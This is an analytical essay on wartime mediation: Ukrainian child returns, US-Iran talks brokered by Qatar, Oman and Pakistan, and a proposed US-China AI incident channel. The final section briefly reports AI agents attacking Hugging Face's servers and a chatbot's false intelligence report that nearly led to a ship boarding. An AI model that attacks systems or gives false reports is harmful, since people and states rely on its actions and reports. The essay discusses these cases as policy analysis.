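Qatar's channel has also slowed, with only four more returns to Ukraine between August 2025 and May 2026. Over the same period, US First Lady Melania Trump became the more active broker. The White House announced that she had helped reunite seven children in December 2025, 15 in February 2026 and seven in April. Lubinets said in June that the last four groups had come home through American efforts. By 25 November she had helped reunite 43 Ukrainian and Russian children, according to PBS News' *Melania Trump reunites her seventh group of Ukrainian and Russian children* (2026).

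Russian figures also suggest that Qatar fell behind the American channel. Lvova-Belova's combined total rose by 35 between August 2025 and late July 2026. According to Sputnik's *俄一男孩返回俄罗斯 四儿童返回乌克兰或前往第三国* (2026), she credited Melania Trump's support with 33 reunions by then. If those 33 are part of the combined total, they account for nearly all of the increase. The American channel was already working before the Iran war began in February 2026, so the war cannot fully explain why Qatar fell behind. Russia probably also saw more benefit in cooperating with the American president's wife while his administration was trying to broker peace.

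Other intermediaries have played smaller or less visible parts. The Vatican works through Cardinal Matteo Zuppi, and Austria and South Africa have offered to help. Lubinets says several other countries help but do not want to say so publicly. At talks in Istanbul in June 2025, Ukraine gave Russia a list of 339 children, whereas the process had usually started with names Russia chose.

### The price of access

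When Qatar announces a return, it usually thanks both commissioners. In February 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs praised Lvova-Belova and Lubinets for their "tireless efforts" (*Qatar Announces its Successful Mediation in Reuniting a New Group of Children*, 2025), and it used the same words in August. In March 2024, Lolwah Al Khater, the minister in charge of the mediation, went further and stressed that Russia had given the children "appropriate care and treatment" while they were away from their families.

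These statements risk making a crime look like a humanitarian service. Lvova-Belova's defence is that Russia looked after children in danger and is now helping families find each other. Each return lets her repeat this defence with the support of a foreign government's thanks, and Russia can limit what it gives up because it decides which children may leave. When she announced in November 2026 that nine more children would join relatives in Ukraine and Germany, she said she was acting on Putin's instructions.

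Qatar's defenders can reply that no child leaves Russia without Moscow's consent, and that Moscow put Lvova-Belova in charge. Ukraine has the most reason to be offended, but it asked for Qatar's mediation and still values it. Lubinets has called Qatar an example of "true humanity and responsible international leadership". In May 2026 the International Coalition for the Return of Ukrainian Children, which has 46 member countries, agreed to promote existing mediation and to coordinate sanctions on those responsible for the deportations, so its members evidently consider the two compatible.

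The reply is a good defence of dealing with Lvova-Belova, and probably of thanking her, but it does little to justify praising Russia's care. Qatar could judge at most how Russia had treated the children Qatari diplomats met, and it had reason to doubt that even they had all been treated well. In November 2023 it had helped bring home Bohdan Yermokhin, a teenager whom Russia had taken from Mariupol and placed with a foster family near Moscow. Russia had also sent him a conscription notice, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Qatar announces return of 6 Ukrainian children from Russia*. Stanovych reports that a Yale research laboratory found that some of the children Russia moved had learned to operate drones and assemble machine guns.

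It is also unclear whether Moscow demands such praise. Russia still works with the First Lady even though the United States belongs to the coalition, whose members condemn the deportations as unlawful. Qatar is not a member, and a small state may have less freedom to criticise because Russia wants more from Washington than from Doha.

Qatar's courtesy does not seem to have protected Russia from legal findings so far. The arrest warrants remain in force. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the unlawful transfer of children, and the UN commission later found that Russia had committed crimes against humanity.

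Ukraine has also been able to make its accusations against Russia in Doha. On 5 December 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, met the emir there and thanked Qatar and other Gulf states for their mediation (Москва 24's *Лавров встретился с эмиром и премьером Катара в ходе визита в Доху* (2026)). The next day Lubinets spoke at the Doha Forum about Russia's deportation of children and called for international action, according to LB.ua's *Форум у Досі* (2026).

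### Whether small exchanges lead to larger ones

Many people hope that enemies who cooperate on something small will learn to cooperate on something bigger. GZERO Media's *Efforts underway to return Ukrainian children from Russia* suggested there was reason to hope that mediation over the children, in which outsiders talked to each side separately, could lead to peace talks with a similar structure.

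Russia and Ukraine seem to have become more willing to deal with each other directly. In April 2024 Lvova-Belova announced that the two sides had held their first in-person talks about displaced children. Lubinets denied it and said that all negotiations went through Qatari diplomats (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia and Ukraine announce exchange of displaced children in conflicting accounts* (2024)). By June 2026 Lubinets was saying openly that he often negotiated with Russian representatives himself. Prisoner exchanges may have contributed as much to this change as the children's cases.

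The best evidence that a channel limited to one issue can expand to others comes from Oleshky, a Russian-occupied town near the front line in southern Ukraine. Food and medicine had been scarce there for months. Melania Trump heard about the town at an event in September 2026 and approached Russian and Ukrainian officials she had worked with on children's cases since the previous year. She and an adviser helped define the terms of a local ceasefire, which lasted from 27 October to 1 November. Nearly 800 of the roughly 2,000 remaining residents left, according to *Trump meets at the White House with Putin envoy*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. The report called the ceasefire the most significant truce since the full-scale invasion. Lubinets and his Russian counterpart, Yana Lantratova, helped run the evacuation.

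Lubinets then announced that Ukraine and Russia had agreed to set up a joint centre for returning civilians from occupied territory (Костенко (2026), in *Лубінець*). If the centre opens and Russia lets it handle children's cases, it could provide the permanent system that has been missing since 2023.

It is harder to say that the children's returns caused the truce. The First Lady had contacts and some credibility from that work, but she is also married to the American president, whom both governments want to please. Qatar had been returning children for about two years longer, but it was not the broker at Oleshky. Putin's envoy said Putin had personally given instructions for the operation. Zelenskyy said, "When Putin wants the fighting to stop, it stops." On that view, Russia's willingness made the truce possible and trust mattered little.

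Prisoner exchanges are a larger test of whether repeated cooperation builds wider trust, because Russia and Ukraine have carried out so many. By August 2026 the United Arab Emirates had mediated 26 times and helped exchange 7,997 detainees, according to The National's *Russia and Ukraine exchange 206 prisoners after UAE mediation* (2026). If repetition were enough, that trust should have been visible when Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November.

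Russia and Ukraine agreed on another large prisoner exchange but announced nothing on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees. The American negotiators saw no trust between the two sides, according to Meduza's *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026). A Ukrainian negotiator, Davyd Arakhamia, was more hopeful and spoke of "good momentum" towards a solution before the end of the year.

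So far in this war, humanitarian exchanges have led mainly to more humanitarian exchanges. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, said the parties seemed ready to negotiate but not to make concessions (Xinhua, *What to know about Russia-U.S.-Ukraine trilateral talks in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). Returning a child does not require either government to give up territory or rely on the other's promises. That may be why the two governments could keep arranging returns for three years while remaining far apart on how to end the war.

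## What happens to a broker when the war reaches it

Qatar took little risk in arranging the return of a few dozen children. Its work with Hamas and Iran was riskier, and in 2025 Iran and Israel attacked Qatari territory less than three months apart. A state with foreign bases, hostile neighbours and a stake in the conflict is easier to draw into a war than Switzerland, and this may be the main weakness of interested brokers.

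War can harm a broker in three ways. Someone may strike its territory because of the troops or negotiators it hosts. It may become a party to the dispute because of its own stake. And a government may negotiate through it while preparing to attack. Qatar and Oman went through all three between June 2025 and December 2026, yet Qatar kept its role as a mediator, while Oman lost its place as lead mediator.

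### Two attacks on Qatar

On 22 June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, joining a war that Israel had begun nine days earlier. Iran retaliated the next day by firing missiles at Al Udeid, the American base in Qatar. Iran gave warning first, air defences shot down nearly all the missiles, and nobody was hurt. Within hours, at Trump's request, Qatar's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, telephoned Tehran and secured Iran's agreement to a ceasefire with Israel.

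On 9 September Israel struck a building in Doha where Hamas leaders were discussing an American proposal for a ceasefire in Gaza. The attack killed five members of Hamas and a Qatari security officer but missed the senior negotiators. Hamas had kept a political office in Doha since 2012. Qatari officials say Washington asked them to host it, and later asked them to host one for the Taliban.

Iran was aiming at an American base in Qatar, and would have had the same reason to attack if Qatar had never mediated. Israel attacked Doha because Hamas's negotiators were there, so that danger came from Qatar's work as a broker. A neutral state that housed the same people would have run some of the same risk, though Israel would probably have been more reluctant to bomb Geneva.

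Qatar got new guarantees after the Israeli attack. On 29 September Netanyahu telephoned Sheikh Mohammed from the White House, apologised, and promised not to repeat the attack. Trump signed an executive order under which the United States regards any armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the peace and security of the United States, and may respond with military force. The order went further than any earlier American promise to Qatar, but it is not a treaty approved by the Senate, and a later president can revoke it. Qatar continued to mediate between Israel and Hamas, which agreed to a ceasefire in Gaza in October.

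The order did not protect Qatar for long. Iran hit the country again in the war that began in February 2026, as Ghanem and Hendawi (2026) report in *Hit by Tehran during war, Qatar quietly aids US-Iran diplomacy*. An American guarantee may well restrain Israel, which depends on American support, but it gives Iran little reason to hold back when the United States is already bombing Iran.

### Talks on Friday, war on Saturday

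Oman helped start the diplomacy that led to the 2013 nuclear agreement, and in spring 2025 it was again mediating between Washington and Tehran. A sixth round of talks was due in Muscat on 15 June, but Israel attacked Iran on 13 June and the round never took place.

The talks Oman hosted in early 2026 ended similarly. On 27 February the Omani foreign minister, Badr al-Busaidi, was in Washington hoping to close a deal, and announced significant and unprecedented progress. According to *A New Mediator*, Rizzo-Banks's analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute, Iran's concessions reportedly went beyond those in its 2015 nuclear agreement with the six powers. Early the next morning the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei and many other senior officials (ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026)).

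An attack on that scale takes more than a night to prepare, so Washington must have been planning for war while it negotiated through Oman. This doesn't prove the talks were a trick, since governments often prepare for war to get better terms, and Trump may have decided late that Iran's offer was not good enough.

Busaidi's account may also have been too optimistic. Oman's messages in 2012 and 2013 had made each side look more ready for a deal than it was, and Oman, which lies on the Strait of Hormuz and saw an attack coming, had a strong reason to announce progress. Oman usually keeps quiet about its mediation, and Rizzo-Banks notes that some analysts thought Busaidi spoke out to show the American public that peace was still possible.

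Whatever Trump intended, Oman could pass on Iran's offer and question the Iranians about it, but it could not guarantee that the United States would not attack. A neutral state could not have given that guarantee either. Switzerland had no warning of the American hostage rescue attempt in 1980, according to its ambassador.

Oman publicly condemned the attack, while its Gulf neighbours avoided second-guessing Washington. It also stayed away from a 35-country meeting on reopening the Strait of Hormuz and congratulated Khamenei's successor, Mojtaba Khamenei. Rizzo-Banks thinks the White House was almost certainly unhappy with the criticism, and that this helps explain why Oman was on the sidelines when serious mediation began some weeks later. This explanation is an inference, and Trump's liking for another mediator may have mattered as much.

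Iran does not seem to have held the failure against Oman. In July it still listed Oman among the mediators it was talking to, according to Pakistan Today's *Iran, Pakistan, Qatar, Oman talks continue to prevent US esc* (2026). Oman had therefore lost standing only with the government that attacked during the talks. A broker that protests such an attack may lose access to the attacker, but if it stays silent, the other side may suspect it of having helped.

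### Whether Iran struck Oman

Reports differ on whether Oman was a target. Rizzo-Banks writes that the war left no Gulf state untouched, "including Oman", and that Oman refused to say Iran was behind strikes in the region. But Anna (2026) reports in *Why is Trump threatening to bomb Oman?*, an Associated Press article from August, that Iran had not targeted Oman in the way it had attacked other Gulf states. Citing the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, Anna writes that drones had attacked Omani ports but no missiles had struck Omani territory. Iran had not claimed the drone attacks, and Oman had not blamed Iran for them.

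The two versions are compatible if "untouched" allows for drones of unknown origin. Iran is the obvious suspect because it was firing drones at other Gulf states at the time, but neither source offers evidence of who launched these. Oman's silence proves little, because accusing Iran would have damaged the relationship that made Oman useful as a broker.

According to the Associated Press, Oman suffered less than its neighbours. Qatar came under Iranian fire and still became one of the two main mediators, so damage did not determine whether a country kept its role.

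### Why both sides accepted Pakistan

Pakistan took over the lead. Its army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, discussed the war with Trump by phone on 22 March, and its prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, spoke to Iran's president the next day, according to DW's *US-Iran deal* (2026). Sharif announced a ceasefire on 7 April. Four days later, Pakistan hosted an American delegation led by Vice President JD Vance and an Iranian one led by the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, in Islamabad.

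Pakistan arranged talks between 300 American and 70 Iranian delegates, who met for 21 hours over three rounds without reaching an agreement. These figures come from *How Pakistan brought Iran and the United States to the table*, Georgetown University in Qatar's interview with Pakistan's ambassador to Qatar, Muhammad Aamer. The university calls the talks the first public face-to-face negotiations between the two countries since 1979, but Kerry and Zarif met openly from 2013 onwards. This was, however, the first time a vice president had led the American side.

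Pakistan had strong interests of its own in mediating between Iran and the US, and they covered all four kinds that Norway, Qatar and Oman have in varying degrees. Chatham House's *What does Pakistan gain from its Iran–US diplomacy?* (2026) sets out most of these motives, and Kurlantzick's *How Pakistan Became the Iran War's Unlikely Peace Negotiator* describes how Pakistan courted Trump.

| Kind of interest | Pakistan's position in 2026 |
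|---|---|
| Alliance | A mutual defence pact with Saudi Arabia, signed in September 2025, when Iran was not yet attacking the kingdom |
| Stake in the outcome | More than 85% of its oil and nearly all its liquefied gas come from the Gulf; it shares a border of some 900 km with Iran, with insurgents on both sides |
| Special ties | Munir's friendship with Trump; the world's second-largest Shia population, after Iran's; close relations with China |
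| Need for standing | Years of isolation, heavy debts and a search for foreign investment |

The war hurt Pakistan at once. To save energy, the government closed schools and put public employees on a four-day week. Protests over Khamenei's killing turned violent in Islamabad and Karachi. Pakistan's defense pact with Saudi Arabia treats an attack on one country as an attack on both, at least on paper. A longer war could therefore have forced Pakistan to choose between fighting Iran and letting down Saudi Arabia, which was lending it billions of dollars.

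Aamer called Pakistan "not a disinterested outsider" but a stakeholder in the fullest sense, and suggested that this was why it had succeeded. In the same interview he asked why a country should not mediate "without seeking any benefit". That is hard to reconcile with the agreements Pakistan had recently signed, on minerals with an American company and on digital payments with an affiliate of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm backed by the Trump family. One of the firm's founders is a son of Steve Witkoff, an American negotiator in the Iran talks.

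These interests explain why Pakistan wanted to mediate, but they don't explain as well why the two sides chose it as mediator. Turkey and Egypt also feared a regional war and took part in the early mediation. Pakistan had an advantage in Washington because Trump trusted Munir. It had nominated Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize in 2025, after he claimed credit for a ceasefire between India and Pakistan, and it praised him often. Kurlantzick recounts that a former Pakistani senator told the Washington Post, "We read him right." The White House also reportedly approved the wording of Sharif's ceasefire announcement before he posted it.

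Despite all this, Iran had reasons not to dismiss Pakistan as Washington's agent. The two neighbours had repaired relations since bombing each other's territory in 2024, and Munir and Sharif had both visited Iran in May 2025. China also supported the effort. Michael Kugelman of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told DW that a joint Chinese–Pakistani initiative showed Iran that Beijing had "formally signed on". China buys much of Iran's oil, so it could press Tehran in a way that Pakistan could not.

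If Kugelman is right, Pakistan was credible partly because each side had a friend either in Pakistan itself or among its backers. That resembles the small, balanced teams of mediators that did best in Menninga's civil war data. The choice of Pakistan also shows how little weight the parties gave to neutrality. Chatham House thought that Pakistan's war with Afghanistan, its uneasy history with Iran and its Saudi pact cast doubt on its claim to be neutral, but Washington and Tehran used it anyway.

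There was also less competition than usual. Aamer said that Pakistan had to step in because some other mediators had become part of the conflict and others were indecisive. He named no countries, but the first description fits Qatar. An attack on a broker's territory may therefore cost it the lead for a time even if it does not end its role. (Aamer, who is posted to Doha, was also careful to call Qatar a "powerhouse of mediation".)

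### Who did what at Bürgenstock

On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum of understanding that gave them 60 days to negotiate a fuller agreement. Three days later their delegations met at the Bürgenstock resort, with Switzerland as host and Pakistan and Qatar as mediators. The first round ended with a joint statement and a roadmap, according to *Pakistan at the Center of US-Iran Peace Talks in Switzerland* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

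Sputnik describes Pakistan as the lead mediator and Qatar as its support. Sources told Ghanem and Hendawi that Pakistan brokered the talks in public while Qatar had an "outsized role" behind the scenes. Both accounts may be true, since mediators do much of their work in private.

Pakistan did more than carry messages. A diplomatic source in Islamabad told DW that Pakistani officials had looked for compromises and coordinated draft proposals. The source had an interest in saying so, but Vance said he had spoken to Munir more than to anyone else over the previous few months. When fighting in Lebanon threatened the process, Pakistan's interior minister went to Tehran twice in a week.

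Dividing the work this way made sense. A host has to keep the delegations safe and comfortable and be acceptable to both governments. It does not have to know what Iran's new leader will accept, or to be able to reach Trump at night. Pakistan and Qatar had those contacts, but Pakistan was fighting Afghanistan and Iran had recently attacked Qatar. Switzerland had represented American interests in Iran for 46 years, so neither side conceded anything by meeting there.

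Switzerland's distance from the war helped it contribute, as did its neutrality. A hotel in the Norwegian mountains would have been about as safe from Iranian missiles, even though Norway belongs to NATO. The parties also did not insist on neutral ground for long. By 2 July Qatari and Pakistani mediators had met the American and Iranian negotiators separately in Doha, and the next meeting was to follow the funeral of Ali Khamenei (Radio Pakistan's *Qatari, Pakistani mediators conclude separate meetings with US, Iranian negotiators in Doha* (2026)).

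### How Oman became a party

The memorandum soon ran into trouble over the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had taken control of much of the shipping there during the war and was using that control as leverage. Shortly after the signing, it began firing at ships that used a US-backed route near the Omani coast. The United States then bombed Iran every night for two weeks in July.

Oman and Iran are the two states on the Strait of Hormuz, so Oman could not simply carry messages about who should control it. It began its own negotiations with Iran on shipping. *Iran and Oman finalise understanding on Strait of Hormuz* (Subash, 2026) reports an Iranian deputy foreign minister as saying that the two had agreed on almost everything by early August. The planned route would run mostly through Iranian waters and partly through Omani waters. The existing temporary routes, including the southern one through Omani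 waters, would close.

Two regional officials quoted by Magdy (2026), in *Trump threatens to bomb Oman*, said the Trump administration objected to Iran and Oman jointly managing the way out of the strait and to Oman's agreement to collect voluntary fees from ships. They said the administration also thought Oman had not been tough enough. An American official told Talcott (2026), in *Trump's Oman threat follows concerns over Hormuz*, that most countries in the region would accept a toll, but Trump wanted to say he had opened the strait without one.

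Reports differ on how much control Oman would have kept. Regional officials told the Associated Press that ships would enter the Gulf by a route Iran controlled and leave by one Oman controlled. But The Jerusalem Post's *Strait agreement requires vessels to coordinate with Tehran on Omani side* cites sources who said ships would have to coordinate with Iran even on Oman's side. If so, the American complaint was partly justified, since Oman would have been helping Iran make a wartime gain permanent.

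Trump had first threatened Oman in May, when he told reporters at a Cabinet meeting that it "will behave just like everybody else, or we will have to blow them up". On 17 August, the day the 60 days ran out, he threatened to bomb Oman if it "gets in the way". The United States had used Omani bases for decades and had relied on Oman's discretion since 2009, but neither gave Oman much protection.

Oman did not back down after the second threat. Eight days later, it and Iran published a framework for a temporary shipping corridor, joint mine clearing and further talks on a permanent route (Schuler, 2026, *Iran and Oman Unveil Framework for Future Management of Strait of Hormuz*). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, visited Muscat in November, and both governments spoke of progress. But Hilotin (2026), in *Iran, Oman move closer to Hormuz shipping 'deal'*, found no sign that a permanent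 arrangement had taken effect.

Oman had to bargain for itself because it has its own waters, ports and trade to protect, whereas a mediator can drop a proposal that one side rejects. The United States judged Oman by what it gave Iran. The Omani–Iranian deal can still be defended as mediation. Egypt's foreign ministry argued in August that it could bring Washington and Tehran back to the table, and Talcott described Oman as still active between them. Reopening the strait would also remove one of the main disputes.

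Pakistan and Qatar also have a great deal at stake in the strait, but neither borders it. Iran cannot ask them to share control of it, so they can urge both sides to reopen it without signing anything Washington opposes. The size of a broker's stake therefore seems to matter less than whether the broker owns part of what the two sides are fighting over. Oman owned no part of what was in dispute in 2013, when the talks were about centrifuges and sanctions.

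### Mediation without a settlement

In late July Trump paused the bombing. Pakistan and Qatar had proposed that the United States and Iran return, as a first step, to the positions they held before 9 July, and both governments had replied (Hürriyet Daily News, *Mideast diplomacy intensifies after US, Iran halt attacks*). Meanwhile, Iran was accusing the United States of violating every provision of the memorandum (Yang, 2026, *Iran says exchange of messages with US continues through mediators*).

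The mediators could not save the memorandum. Munir travelled to Tehran in August to try to revive it, and Sheikh Mohammed was due there on the 27th, but Trump said that he had "no time schedule" for ending the conflict (Naharnet's *Faltering diplomatic efforts to end Iran war continue* (2026)). From September Iran offered a seven-day plan under which the United States would lift its blockade of Iranian ports and release frozen assets, and Iran would then reopen the strait. By 7 November Washington had not accepted the plan and was carrying out what it called limited strikes, according to Times of Oman's *US-Iran mediation efforts ongoing to prevent escalation* (2026).

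Hopeful statements continued. On 30 October an American envoy credited Qatar and Pakistan with helping the diplomacy and called a deal "very close" (Hilotin's *US envoy pushes for 'timeout', credits Qatar, Pakistan*). At the Doha Forum on 5 December, Qatar reported progress in the talks (Euronews' *Qatar reports progress in US-Iran talks at Doha Forum*, 2026). But the parties sounded further apart. On 4 December Iran's top security official said that Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, and Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its attacks once it had a new government (CBS News' *Live Updates*).

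Araghchi told a Qatari television station on 6 December that the Americans had betrayed every negotiation partway through, by starting a war or breaking their agreements. "It was the Americans who bombed the negotiating table", he said. Washington would answer that Iran was attacking merchant ships while the memorandum was in force. But two rounds of Omani mediation did end in attacks on Iran, in June 2025 and February 2026, and any broker that now brings Tehran an American offer has to overcome that record. Pakistan's friendship with Trump may help it learn what he wants, but Pakistan cannot assure Iran that he won't soon change his mind.

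Qatar says it will continue mediating. A foreign ministry official admitted that the process had been long and arduous but argued that even partial success was worthwhile if it prevented bloodshed (Adly (2026), *Qatar resolute in efforts to revive US-Iran talks*). Qatar also has an economic reason to persist. Its energy minister told the Doha Forum that the Hormuz crisis had cost the country billions, and it cannot export its gas by sea without passing through the strait. A distant neutral state could leave the talks with few consequences, but Qatar would still be exposed to a war nearby.

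## What the United States and China would need a third party for in AI safety

The United States and Iran needed brokers partly because neither had an embassy in the other's capital. The United States and China have embassies, their presidents met three times between May and November 2026, and in September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. A third state would be worth involving only if it could do something that direct contact cannot. That depends on what the two governments have to tell each other, because passing on a warning about a runaway AI system is a very different job from passing on a promise to slow development.

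### Five tasks

AI safety contact between the two countries would involve at least five tasks. The ratings below are rough, and a real case could differ.

| Task | Speed | Secrecy | Technical skill | Proof the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of an AI incident | Minutes or hours | High until the danger has passed | Enough to explain what the system is doing and how to stop it | Little, since a false alarm usually costs less than an ignored real one |
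| Asking whether a government ordered a cyberattack or lost control of the system behind it | Hours, before the victim retaliates | Very high | High, to interpret logs and code | A great deal, because a government that ordered the attack would also call it an accident |
| Sharing test results | Weeks or months | High for results, lower for methods | Very high | Some, though the receiver may be able to repeat the test |
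| Comparing risk assessments | Months | Low to moderate | High | Little, since neither side has to act on the other's view |
| Promising restraint | Months or years | High during the bargaining | High, to define a breach | A great deal, for as long as the promise lasts |

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh's preview of research by the think tank IAPS, defines an incident as a specific event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. For example, a group might steal a powerful model and spread it around the world. An official who takes a call about an incident has to understand what has happened and how serious it is. The two countries' existing Defense Telephone Link is unsuitable because a call requires 48 hours' notice and the people on it don't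 have to know anything about AI.

In 2026 AI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed OpenAI's management, not "a group of agents", according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have had to guess whether Washington had sent them. Karson and Koh propose keeping attribution out of the incident channel and dealing with clearly hostile acts elsewhere. That would keep accusations from overwhelming the channel, but a government under attack would still need somewhere to ask whether the other government had ordered it.

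Test results are sensitive because they can show where a model is weak or what harm it could do. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, thinks the two sides can discuss how to organise "red teams", which deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but should not share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology or reveal how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data.

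The two sides also differ in what they can check. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that almost all Chinese models are open. Americans can therefore download most of them and run their own tests. In July 2026 the US government was restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users, so a Chinese official who received test results for it would have had to take them on trust.

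Even comparing risk assessments can be difficult, because the same term can have more than one meaning. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, says that when President Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean that it protects users or that it protects Chinese technology from foreigners.

Promises of restraint range from keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons to slowing AI development. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued for discussing the pace at which the most advanced AI is developed. Promises that nobody can check have a poor record. In 2015, the two governments agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable because it depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge.

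### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and MacCarthy and Schonander write that the discussion turned to politics and trade. According to Singer, the Chinese side wanted the United States to lift its export controls, while the Americans wanted to talk about the most extreme risks of AI.

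Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Singer thinks the Geneva talks made no meaningful progress, but the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits them with this understanding. But the understanding required little of either side. MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither government made its position depend on the other's, and that they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

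The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. That April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and officials in both countries worried about who else might soon have such a tool. When President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, he and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said the talks would start within four to eight weeks and aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

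The talks started four months later, on 20 September, when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. They talked for eight hours, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the AI part as a first dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

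Five days later the proposal appeared among the official results of Xi's state visit to Washington. The two governments published almost the same text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. They agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The Chinese version, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

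These few sentences are the main written basis for AI safety contact between the two governments. They do not define an incident, name an office on either side or set a deadline for replies. Huxiu reported in late September that China had not clearly said who would answer on its side, and that the two governments still had to settle who decides what counts as a serious threat. A week after the agreement, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described the system as something Washington would propose. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the channel was working or that it had used it.

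Huxiu suggests that a near-accident at sea prompted the agreement. CNN reported on 18 September that an American military intelligence analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran that spring. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the case.

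The timing does not support Huxiu's suggestion very well. The presidents had agreed on a dialogue in May, and Axios reported the day before CNN's story that the New York talks would cover AI. However, American officials may have known about the ship for months. The case is still a good example of what the channel might be for. If the Americans had boarded the ship, Washington would have had to persuade Beijing that it had acted on a chatbot's mistake and had not meant to provoke China.

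Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in Shenzhen.

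The main result Bessent announced, in an interview with CNBC, was that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is much broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is Bessent's account in that interview. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

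### Suspicion, chips and unanswered calls

Many Chinese analysts suspect that American talk of safety is a way of holding China back. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wants the two countries to share information about incidents and methods for testing models. But she says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. She also warns against using safety as an excuse to restrict open models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

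American proposals give her some reason for this. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has written that talks should aim for agreements that place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think pressing China to give up open models would look like a backdoor attempt to weaken its industry, so they want the talks to stay a technical exchange in which neither side trades concessions.

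Some Americans suspect that China will use the talks to gain time, and Kimmel describes a camp in Washington that expects Beijing to drag them out and give up very little. Karson and Koh mention a related worry, that China will ask for concessions merely for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to fear roughly the same things, since neither will then treat the channel as a favour to the other. That seems right, but the channel would then depend on both governments staying worried.

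Looser export controls on advanced chips are the concession China would most obviously want. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, and MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the two subjects should stay separate. So far the governments have kept them separate. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that negotiators kept chip controls out of the September talks. China attended those talks even though American agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of "distillation", meaning training their models on the output of American ones. The presidents still met three days after the US Commerce Department tightened access to chips in November.

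But the same few people deal with both subjects. In a video call with Bessent and Greer on 6 November, He Lifeng, China's lead official for trade with the United States, expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026)). Kimmel thinks export controls belong in the economic channels. The governments have put the AI dialogue there too, so a serious quarrel about chips could easily stop it.

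The choice of Bessent and He also affects whether anyone can follow through. An American official told Axios that it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and Greer manage relations with China. Karson and Koh had instead suggested the State Department, supported by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates new models with American AI companies. On the Chinese side, they suggested the foreign ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. A treasury secretary and a vice premier can probably get a decision from their presidents faster than those offices could, but they are less able to judge in an emergency whether a strange pattern of network traffic comes from an AI system out of control.

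Neither the United States nor China has a well-developed domestic system for reporting AI incidents, so either government might not hear from its own companies in time to warn the other.

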